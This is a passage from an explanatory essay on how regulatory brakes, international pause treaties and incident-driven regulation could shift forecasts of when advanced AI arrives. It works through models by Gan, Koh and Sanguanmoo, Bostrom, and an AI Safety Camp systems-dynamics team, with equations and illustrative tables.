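To find a policy that does keep both promises, Gan uses what the paper calls the replay identity. Computing power grows while a lab waits, so a lab that starts its climb $\tau$ months late can follow the original path exactly with a smaller share:

$$x_0\,e^{-G\tau}\,K(\tau + u) = x_0\,K(u) \quad \text{for every } u \ge 0.$$

Here $x_0$ is the full-speed research share, *G* is the growth rate of computing power and *u* is the time since the lab started climbing. Both sides of the equation are the research computing power at the same stage of the climb. If they are equal, the delayed lab takes the same later steps, each exactly $\tau$ months late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late needs 12.5% of it for capability research instead of 50%.

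In the policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the lab puts everything into safety research for 12 months while capability stays at the Automated Coder level. It then repeats the full-speed path with 12.5% of its computing power and gives the other 87.5% to safety. This meets the ceiling and the deadline as long as productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's bounds don't settle whether any policy could meet both.

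At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75% assumes a productivity of 1, and full speed would be riskier at 0.69. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two, because the lab serves nobody until month 30. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below 1, a version with 7.5 months of learning also leaves about an 8% risk, and customers lose only 4.1% over five years.

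Learn-then-replay also puts arrival at month 30, as the slow-just-enough rule does, but the delay comes at low capability instead of high capability. At month 24, capability is about 0.29 under learn-then-replay and about 0.77 under slow-just-enough. Knowing only that a risk ceiling is in force therefore isn't enough to predict which path capability will follow.

Gan favors early learning, while the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth more late in the takeoff. They disagree because Gan's scenario assumes that stronger models don't make safety research more productive and that knowledge gained on weak models protects strong ones just as well. When Gan instead assumed that safety research became three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and that half of the early knowledge was lost along the way, the best start for a 12-month safety pause moved from month 0 to month 9.2.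 Waiting until then lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, and neither pause met the monthly ceiling.

### An arrival date that depends on an unmeasured number

All these numbers come from judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and 40% probabilities, the three companies and the year of permitted delay. Gan then calculated that safety research would need a productivity of 8.3% a month to lower the probability from 75% to 40%, treating the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start with computing power held constant. Gan says the results show what the example's judgements imply, and that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

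That unmeasured productivity affects a timeline more than any other setting does. The table varies only the productivity and holds the ceiling and the underlying dangers fixed. Its arrival months are the 18 months at full speed plus Gan's delays.

| Productivity of safety research | Arrival with the ceiling | Catastrophe risk with the ceiling | Catastrophe risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | month 30 | 65% | 75% |
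| Half | month 51 | 88% | 94% |
| A quarter | month 94 | 99% | 98% |

If the three cases are equally likely, the median arrival is month 51 and the mean is month 58. Without the ceiling, AI would arrive at month 18 in every case. A risk ceiling therefore stretches the late part of the distribution of arrival dates, even if everyone obeys it. A fixed research share of 7.7% would instead give month 30 in all three cases and let the risk vary. Pollution policy has the same trade-off, since a tax fixes the price of emissions and leaves the quantity uncertain, and a quota does the reverse.

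The long delays also assume that the government keeps the ceiling in place. A government that fears losing its lead after a year is unlikely to wait until month 94, so a timeline model needs a rule for lifting the ceiling too. When research is very weak, the ceiling can raise the total risk, because the lab operates a dangerous model for many more months.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

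A brake can also adapt without anyone calculating a monthly chance of catastrophe. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that scales up a technology which may turn out to be good or harmful. The company learns about the technology's effects by using it more and by waiting, since some effects only show with time. It can't reverse what it has scaled up. It also gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad.

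Their proposed rule, an adaptive speed limit, caps the level $\ell_t$ that the technology may reach in each period. The company pays nothing below the cap $\bar\ell_t$ and faces an infinite penalty above it:

$$\text{penalty}_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar\ell_t \\ \infty & \text{if } \ell_t > \bar\ell_t. \end{cases}$$

The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using whatever it has learned so far.

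Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good, with a benefit to society of 1 a year, and a 20% chance of being bad, with a harm of 3 a year. After one year everyone will know which it is. Launching now is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 a year, or 0.4 over two years. Waiting a year and launching only if it is good is worth 0.8, so the cap is zero in the first year and lifts in the second if the technology is good. A company that bears a third of the harm would get 1.2 from launching now and 0.8 from waiting, so without the cap it would launch now.

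Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however it weighs gains and harms within their assumptions. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can beat the regulator's preferred path. If it knows more and chooses to go slower than the cap, it has usually learned bad news, and society benefits from its caution.

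They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never later have another rule available that did at least as well in every case and better in some. That matters for forecasting, because a brake that the regulator will want to drop may not last. The proof assumes one company and a regulator who pursues society's interests, and does not cover a rival country or a change of government.

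The same framework can include safety research by letting a harmful technology become safe at a rate that falls or stays the same as its scale increases. Waiting then provides protection as well as information, as in Gan's model. Even so, Gan's brake tightens as capability rises unless safety knowledge keeps up, while an adaptive speed limit may loosen at high capability if using the technology has shown it to be harmless. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not specify the cap's level, who should set it or how to enforce it, so their result supports a type of brake but implies no arrival date.

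### Can anyone measure the hazard?

The most serious objection to a risk ceiling is that nobody can measure the risk it limits. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the understanding of AI risk "nascent" and gives this as one reason thresholds are hard to set. The AI Futures Project's proposal would require quantitative risk estimates, and the group acknowledges that an existing outside assessment of AI companies, by the research organisation METR, contains none. It is also hard to define when a takeover has happened. It could be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only after a billion deaths, by which point a government may have lost the power to intervene.

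Gan argues that a regulator needs only evidence that the productivity of safety research lies above some minimum, such as 0.69, not a precise value. But Gan's model still assumes that assessors know the hazard of an AI model with no safety knowledge behind it.

The assessors' estimate of that hazard can determine whether they apply the brake at all. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. If the total risk at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, with the same shape over time, the hazard would peak at about 0.044 a month, just below the ceiling of 0.049. Assessors who believed this would never tell the lab to slow down, and AI would arrive at month 18. Gan keeps the delay at a year for these lower estimates by tightening the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0018 a month at 5%, but a legal limit of 1% a month wouldn't tighten automatically. A forecaster therefore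 has to predict the assessors' opinions as well as the technology.

Late measurement also lets risk exceed the ceiling. If the assessors' estimates are three months out of date, the lab keeps going at full speed until month 16.1. By Gan's equations, the hazard is then about 0.19 a month, nearly four times the ceiling, and half of it is state hazard, which stopping doesn't remove. To get back under the ceiling, the lab would have to halt for about three and a half months, with its research computing power moved into safety work.

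The other main worry is pressure on the assessors. Companies would lobby them to find low risks, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to build an institution that resists this. A government could also pressure them to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that a judgement was biased. Compute floors are less vulnerable to such pressure because they apply equally to every company and require less judgement, so a company that bribed officials to ignore a violation would be easier to catch. The group also worries that a badly run risk ceiling would crowd out rules that are harder to game.

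Its main reply is that regulators would begin with a pause or compute floors, which need little preparation, and move to a risk ceiling once competent assessors exist. That order makes the ceiling the least likely of the group's options to be ready in time. In Gan's scenario, the assessors would need to be at work by about month 13 of the takeoff, when the lab, at full speed, is less than five months from the milestone.

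## A pause just below superintelligence, and what happens when it ends

A brake that binds only American companies can delay AI by about a year before Chinese companies catch up. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China agree to brake together. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this scenario, and would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. According to Gan's summary, the two governments reach the deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

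The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and considers it "plausible enough to aim for". Its announcement gives no probability that governments will adopt the plan, so anyone using 2040 in a forecast has to estimate one. If the chance of adoption were 10%, the plan would account for a tenth of the distribution of arrival dates and barely move the median.

### A moving ceiling

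*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the brake begins. Several shocks like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model convince the US government that it is losing control of AI. China agrees to a deal partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

From then on, the brake depends on the capability index. The two countries cap how capable AI may be and raise the cap together until the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human minds. They stop there because they expect guarded data centres to contain AI of that level even if it is hostile, which would not work for superintelligence. If an index of 1 marks superintelligence, the plan deliberately creates the pile-up by holding capability just below 1 for about five years.

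To check compliance, inspectors would trace chips through customer records and the few companies that design and make them. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

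The end of the pause depends on evidence of safety. Governments hand over powers such as control of nuclear weapons once they are very confident that the AI systems share human aims. The scenario places this around 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, superintelligence follows soon afterwards only for the sake of the story, and if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait until then.

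The deal has to produce results within a decade or two, because it probably won't last much longer. Astral Codex Ten points to the START nuclear arms treaties, which held for a few decades before a suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which by its count barely lasted two years. Cheaper hardware also makes dangerous AI easier to build in secret. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* similarly rejects a permanent pause, which the scenario calls Plan S, because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and the race would resume.

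### Compute that builds up during a pause

A pause in capability research doesn't stop factories from making chips. When the pause ends, companies can put all the accumulated computing power into research at once. In Gan's agreement model, a pause of *d* months at the Automated Coder shortens the takeoff period that follows from 18 months to *T(d)* months, where

$$e^{\gamma T(d)} = 1 + \left(e^{18\gamma} - 1\right)e^{-\gamma d}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\ln 2}{12}.$$

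The table gives the formula's results for pauses of different lengths, assuming the leading lab returns to its usual research share when the pause ends.

| Length of pause | Takeoff after release | Takeoff ends | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.0 months | month 18.0 | none |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | month 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | month 39.6 | 21.6 months |
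| 60 months | 1.0 month | month 61.0 | 43.0 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by only five months. A modeller who adds the full year to the arrival date would overestimate the delay by more than a factor of two.

Plan A would hold back software progress from about 2030 while the stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this buildup to stacking firewood inside a city that is trying to keep a fire out. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the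 same year of progress would take less than a day.

Those speeds depend heavily on the assumed return on compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, ten times the compute makes research only about three times faster, so the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. Even so, superintelligence would arrive almost as soon as the deal collapsed.

Companies are allowed to keep researching new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms also accumulate, so a country that broke the deal could start using all of them immediately.

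### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A deals with the stored compute by letting each side destroy the other's. As Forethought describes it, the US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China detected a violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same threat from the US. Chip factories and robots would also have to be where the other side could easily destroy them, because a country that kept them could quickly rebuild.

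If the threat worked every time, a collapse of the deal would remove most of the compute that had built up. Each country would keep some chips in storage, roughly as many as it held before the deal. The race would resume with about the old amount of hardware, but the published algorithms would be better.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If detection takes several days, the explosion could finish first, or the cheating country could have time to copy its AI out of the data centres. Destroying the compute could also take too long if the cheater had disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to guard its buildings. Adding a third power, such as Europe, makes the arrangement harder still, because the US might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres.

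The main worry is that the other country would choose not to respond to a violation. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it would also stop China from destroying American data centres after a violation, since the US would then destroy China's. China would also lose ground, going from more than half as much compute as the US while the deal lasted to only about a tenth as much if both countries were left with their stored chips.

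A president who ordered the destruction would be wrecking the machines that support nearly everyone. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy.

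How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster would add little danger. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10%, the stored chips could cause the event the plan is meant to prevent.

### Pausing hardware instead

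Forethought would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Little compute would then build up, so a collapse of the pause would be less sudden. Governments could also change course more easily, since adding chips later is much simpler than persuading countries to destroy chips they already have.

The drawback is safety, because developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, while those with little may need efficient models whose reasoning people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. It is sympathetic to Plan A overall but worries that publishing algorithms and sharing out compute would leave China in a much stronger position if the deal failed.

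One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such ideas. A reply pointed out that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. One author added that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if enough political support appeared. Another reply, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, argued that sudden breakthroughs in AI design that work with little compute have been rare.

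Another participant preferred heavy restrictions on compute while algorithms continue to improve, and guessed, without giving a calculation, that in many cases this would delay AI by 15 to 30 years. If the guess is right, a hardware pause would delay AI longer than Plan A does and leave less stored compute at the end.

### Why an agreement has a clock

Without mutual destruction, a country that catches its rival cheating can respond only by restarting its own research before the rival overtakes it. Gan calculates how much time the country would have and whether that is enough to deter both sides from cheating.

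In the model, a follower starts six months behind a leader, and both pause. If the follower secretly resumes, its speed is

$$\frac{dc_F}{dt} = a(t) + 0.106\,(c_L - c_F).$$

Here $c_L$ and $c_F$ are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, and $a(t)$ is the follower's own research speed. The last term is learning from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. This learning supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but the last part depends on the follower's own research.

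That research doubles in speed every year as compute builds up, so after two years of pause it is four times as fast. If *a* stayed constant during the chase, the catch-up time would fall from about 15.9 months at the start of the pause to 7.0 months two years later, with no change in the visible gap between the countries. In the full model, *a* also grows during the chase, which gives the 12 and 5.74 months mentioned earlier.

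Whether this matters depends on what each country gains by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other never responds, and 1.0 if both race. A country that goes on waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6, so restarting is worthwhile if it discovers the cheating in time. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

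$$2.5 \ge \left(1 - e^{-mw}\right) \times 1.0 + e^{-mw} \times 3.2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} = \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

A shorter response window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. That limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month, so the response window has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by 1.8, more than it gains from the deal.

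| Change to Gan's example | Response window needed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
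| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | never starts |

In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matched safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a shorter window is enough.

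The agreement holds past month 31.8 because only 4.2 months of the pause then remain, which is how long the follower would need to catch up. A follower that began cheating later would still be behind when the leader restarted on schedule. Halving the cost of monitoring therefore lets the agreement last the whole pause.

These dates are less certain than the decimals suggest. Gan has no evidence for the national payoffs and says the results are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Racing is also an equilibrium throughout, so cooperation could fail in the first month. The model leaves out any trust built by repeated renewals, which could make cooperation last longer than the table shows.

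The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A follower that cheated from the beginning would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6. This is because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability, and once ahead, it has nobody to learn from. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

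The risks assumed in the game are also milder than those in Gan's takeoff scenario. If a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause lowers that chance, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the standard monitoring cost, cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

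### How long should a forecast assume a pause lasts?

Plan A's pause comes at a higher level of capability than Gan's and relies on a different threat, so Gan's figures in months don't apply to it. The direction of change does apply. If compute keeps growing, a pause becomes harder to sustain, and the hazard of collapse should rise with time. The heavy-tailed pauses in earlier examples assumed that the hazard falls with time, which may suit a domestic regulator but seems less likely for a treaty between rivals who are both accumulating chips.

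Suppose a pause begins in 2035 and is scheduled to end in 2040. Because of stored compute, superintelligence arrives almost immediately when the pause ends, whether it ends on schedule or collapses. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Assumption about the pause | Collapse by 2037 | Collapse by 2040 | 10th percentile of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lasts five years | 0% | 0% | 2040 |
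| Constant collapse hazard of 0.1 a year | 18% | 39% | early 2036 |
| Collapse hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.04 a year each year | 8% | 39% | spring 2037 |

A forecast that assumes the pause lasts the full five years misses a 39% chance of earlier arrival. The error doesn't show in the median, which is 2040 in every row. Even if the pause has survived to 2039, the chance that it collapses in its final year is still about 10% with the constant hazard and 16% with the rising one.

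A model with an agreed pause should also make the speed of progress after the pause depend on how much compute built up during it, and make the hazard of collapse depend on monitoring and on how evenly matched the rivals are. If the deal includes mutual destruction, the model needs a probability that someone carries it out, because superintelligence might be months or years away after a collapse if they do, but could be days away if they don't.

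### A shorter pause, later in development

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for a shorter pause than Plan A's. He suggests moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so a longer delay could mean that more of them die. People who also give weight to future generations might accept a much longer pause.

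In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. Launching it now carries a probability $p_0$ of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk at a continuous rate *r* a year. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right), \qquad m_0 = \frac{1}{40},\; m_1 = \frac{1}{1400},$$

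where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the term in brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. With a 20% initial risk, the best wait is about eight months if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, 2.6 years if it removes half, and 1.3 years if it removes 90%. Waiting longest pays at middling rates of progress, because very slow research gives little in return for delay and very fast research finishes early.

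The case for pausing late comes from a second model, in which the rate of safety progress changes. Researchers learn quickly once they can study the actual AGI system instead of weaker predecessors. Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years. The length of the pause depends on this pattern of progress, which he assumes rather than measures.

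In a timeline forecast, such a pause delays AGI only if the milestone requires a commercially available system, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy no longer has a fixed end date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In a forecast that uses this rule, uncertainty about how safe the system is becomes uncertainty about when the pause ends.

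Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to try again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push development into military programmes. Chips and algorithms that improve during a pause could make progress explosive when it resumes, which is the danger Forethought sees in Plan A. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

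How a pause ends depends partly on who imposed it. A leading company that pauses alone has to resume when a competitor catches up, so its pause is short. Bostrom expects a government moratorium to last longer, especially if it grows out of a mass movement against AI instead of a technical judgement. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. Gan's model suggests that the same ban could also fail quickly if monitoring is too expensive. Forecasts should therefore give an international pause a wide range of possible lengths, with some probability that it collapses within two years and some that it never ends.

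## A feedback model in which incidents and public grievance produce regulation

The treaty in Plan A and the pause that Bostrom recommends both begin when governments or companies decide to slow down. A fuller model would show how earlier events, such as accidents and public anger, lead to that decision. A team at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme for AI safety projects, built such a model in early 2026. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (Will Petillo and colleagues, 2026) explains how they built it and what they learned.

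The camp announced the project as a way to map routes to an international treaty pausing AI, for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. The project did not assume that a treaty was the best policy, but its aim shaped the model, because the team kept a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop related to limiting AI capability.

### From capability to regulation and back

System dynamics models consist of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it changes, like water coming out of the tap. The modeller chooses some settings, and a computer calculates the flows and updates the stocks at each small time step. A stock that affects its own flow forms a feedback loop. The loop is reinforcing if growth leads to more growth, and balancing if growth leads to something that holds it back.

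Petillo and colleagues' model has three layers. Reality contains the technology and the market, Perception contains present and future harms, and Response contains the politics. The loop that matters most for a timeline runs through all three. More capable AI harms society now and is harder to control, which raises the risk of worse harm later. Both the present harm and the future risk increase public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability.

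In this model, the regulatory brake depends on capability only indirectly, through the harm that people experience or fear. Two AI systems with the same capability could lead to very different regulation if only one of them caused a public disaster.

Other feedback loops counteract the regulatory brake or operate alongside it. Better AI improves the tools for building AI and attracts investment, both of which increase capability further. Safety researchers also benefit from better tools and more advanced models to study, but the same advances make a misaligned system more powerful.

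Activists help turn harm into regulation faster, and vested interests obstruct this process. As AI grows, the economy depends on it more, and the industry can spend more on lobbying against a pause. Companies can also make voluntary commitments that make binding rules seem less necessary, or redefine "safety" to mean low-stakes problems. If politicians worry mainly about losing to a rival country, they give safety lower priority. Petillo and colleagues think visible incidents and scandals could disrupt this resistance to regulation.

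### When limits catch up with growth

The team also built a much smaller model in which a capacity feeds its own growth and a limiter responds to it. The result depends on how fast capacity accelerates and how fast the gap between capacity and limiter turns into more limiter. If the second rate is lower than the first, capacity grows exponentially. If the rates are equal, it grows linearly, and if the second is higher, it levels off.

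The post describes this result in words and graphs, and leaves the full model's parameters to separate documentation. The equations here are a reconstruction that fits the description, and the rates in the examples are invented. Other equations might fit too. Let *C* be capacity, here AI capability, and *L* the limiter, here regulation:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a(C - L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = b(C - L).$$

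With no regulation, *L* is zero and capability grows exponentially at the rate *a*. When *L* reaches *C*, growth stops. The rate *b* measures how quickly society imposes limits in response to unregulated capability.

To solve the equations, subtract one from the other. The gap *G* = *C* − *L* then follows

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (a - b)\,G, \qquad G(t) = G_0\,e^{(a-b)t},$$

where $G_0$ is the gap at the start. Putting this back into the equation for capability and adding up its growth from the starting level $C_0$ gives

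$$C(t) = C_0 + a\,G_0\,\frac{e^{(a-b)t} - 1}{a - b} \quad (a \ne b), \qquad C(t) = C_0 + a\,G_0\,t \quad (a = b).$$

If *b* is below *a*, the gap keeps widening and capability grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capability rises by the same amount each year. If *b* is above *a*, the gap shrinks towards zero and capability approaches a ceiling:

$$C_\infty = C_0 + \frac{a\,G_0}{b - a} = C_0 + \frac{G_0}{b/a - 1}.$$

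The last form agrees with the team's finding that everything except the ratio of the two rates changes only the timing and the level of the cutoff. Doubling both rates leaves *b/a* unchanged, and capability follows the same curve in half the time.

A timeline forecast depends on that timing and level. Petillo and colleagues measure capability on a scale where 1 means full AGI. This scale differs from the capability index because self-reinforcing growth has to start above zero. Suppose capability starts at 0.1 with no regulation in place, and *a* is 0.5 a year, so unregulated capability doubles about every 17 months.

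| Conversion rate *b*, per year | Ratio *b/a* | Long-run path | Full AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | exponential growth | year 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | slower exponential growth | year 6.8 |
| 0.50 | 1 | rises by 0.05 a year | year 18 |
| 0.51 | 1.02 | levels off at 5.1 | year 19.8 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | levels off at 1.1 | year 46 |
| 0.56 | 1.12 | levels off at 0.93 | never |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | levels off at 0.30 | never |

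Regulation can win the race in the team's sense and still fail to prevent AGI. To prevent it in this example, the ratio has to exceed about 1.11, because a ceiling above 1 means regulation came too late. Ceilings above 1 have no further meaning, since the team says many of the full model's assumptions break down at full AGI.

Close to the boundary, the ceiling is extremely sensitive to the conversion rate. If *b* is estimated at 0.55 and the estimate could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.35, and AGI might arrive within a few decades or never. At 0.75, the same error moves the ceiling only between 0.29 and 0.31. Nobody has measured the rate at which public grievance about AI becomes regulation, and estimating it to within 0.01 would be very difficult.

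The ratio can also change as capability rises. If AI starts to speed up its own development and *a* doubles to 1 while *b* stays at 0.75, regulation that would have held capability at 0.30 only delays full AGI. Starting from the same 0.1, AI reaches it in 4.7 years, compared with 2.3 years at this speed without regulation. As with a per-month trigger, regulation has less time to act when progress is faster.

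### Losses and delays between an incident and a law

An incident leads to restraints only if people hear about it, become angry, and put pressure on politicians, and the politicians then act. Petillo and colleagues find that each of these steps weakens the incident's effect and adds some delay. Experts' warnings can also get lost if researchers have given up hope or whistleblowers lack legal protection.

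The losses at each step multiply. Suppose the conversion rate would be 1.5 a year without losses, and each step passes on 80% of what reaches it. With four steps, the rate falls to 0.61 and capability levels off at about 0.54. With five steps, the rate falls to 0.49, just below the acceleration rate of 0.5, and AI reaches full AGI in about 17 years. An extra committee or weaker press coverage could therefore determine whether capability levels off before full AGI.

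The team therefore wants steps that amplify the signal. The public might react more strongly than an incident seems to deserve because people misunderstand it, want to punish someone, or make a reasonable guess about what it implies for the future. Politicians might also go further than voters demand. In the five-step example, a public reaction 25% stronger than usual at one step would cancel the loss from the extra step and restore the ceiling of 0.54.

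A regulatory brake that depends on public overreaction may be hard to sustain once people calm down. The equations leave this out because they include no way for grievance to fade.

Delay works differently from loss. To add it, let today's new regulation respond to the gap as it was *d* years ago:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = b\,\big[C(t-d) - L(t-d)\big].$$

The table uses a conversion rate of 0.75 a year, which is high enough to stop capability at 0.30 if there is no delay. It assumes that no regulation takes effect in the first *d* years, that capability never falls, and that governments never loosen limits.

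| Delay | What happens to capability |
|---|---|
| None | levels off at 0.30 |
| 8 months | levels off at 0.30 |
| 1 year | stops at 0.34 |
| 2 years | stops at 0.84 |
| 3 years | reaches full AGI in year 4.8 |

A short delay does almost no harm, because regulation has time to catch up with slow growth. With a three-year delay, the same political response postpones AGI by less than three months compared with no regulation. If the delay exceeds 4.6 years, no conversion rate can help. Doubling both *a* and *b* would give a one-year delay the effect that a two-year delay has here.

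This supports Petillo and colleagues' argument that even bills that only require transparency, such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the US, could matter a great deal if they let governments respond much faster to a later incident. With these invented numbers, cutting the delay from three years to one would turn a negligible brake into a lasting one. A transparency law might not cut the delay that much, because a parliament could learn of an incident sooner and still take just as long to vote.

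Lobbying can undo a brake that has almost stopped capability growth. Suppose the conversion rate is 0.75 with no delay, and the industry's lobbying halves it when capability reaches 0.25, in about year 5.5. By then only a quarter of the original gap is left, but the conversion rate is now below the acceleration rate, so the gap starts to widen again. AI reaches full AGI in about year 23, whereas without the lobbying it would have levelled off at 0.30. A forecaster who saw capability nearly stall in year 5 would probably have concluded that regulation had worked.

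### A smooth incident rate hides the spread of arrival dates

Harms that provoke public anger often come as major news events, at unpredictable intervals. Petillo and colleagues model only quantities that change continuously, so they replace these events with an "incident rate", which they describe as closer to an expected value. They acknowledge that this is artificial. The simplification is a major drawback for a timeline forecast because every run with the same settings gives the same arrival date.

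In an extreme case, capability still grows at 0.5 a year from 0.1, but a single headline disaster replaces the gradual build-up of regulation. The disaster has a constant hazard of *b* a year, and when it happens, governments immediately and permanently halt AI at its current level. Average capability across many runs is exactly the same at every date as in the smooth model with the same *b*, but the arrival dates are very different.

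| *b*, per year | Smooth regulation | One random disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | AGI in year 6.8 | 32% chance of AGI in year 4.6, otherwise never |
| 0.50 | AGI in year 18 | 10% chance of AGI in year 4.6, otherwise never |
| 0.75 | never | 3% chance of AGI in year 4.6, otherwise never |

AGI arrives only if no disaster happens in the first 4.6 years, which has probability $e^{-4.6b}$. In the top row, the smooth model predicts AGI at 6.8 years, which is impossible in the random version. In the bottom row, the smooth model gives no chance of AGI, although about one run in 30 of the random version reaches it without a disaster. Those runs arrive as early as they would with no regulation, so someone using the smooth model to plan for early AGI would miss the cases that matter most to them.

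Most real incidents would have a smaller effect than this. If each one closed half the gap and incidents happened at a rate of 0.5 a year, average capability would again match the top row's. One run in ten would have no incident by year 4.6 and would arrive then. The rest would all arrive eventually, on dates spread over many years. A modeller could reproduce this spread by drawing incidents at random, as an incident-count trigger does, and running the model thousands of times.

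Averaging also hides the size of incidents. Ten minor scandals could add the same amount to the incident rate as one catastrophe, but the catastrophe might lead to a law within weeks while the scandals are forgotten. The serious incidents of 2026 could help a modeller judge how much size matters, though one year provides very few cases.

### The charge of false precision

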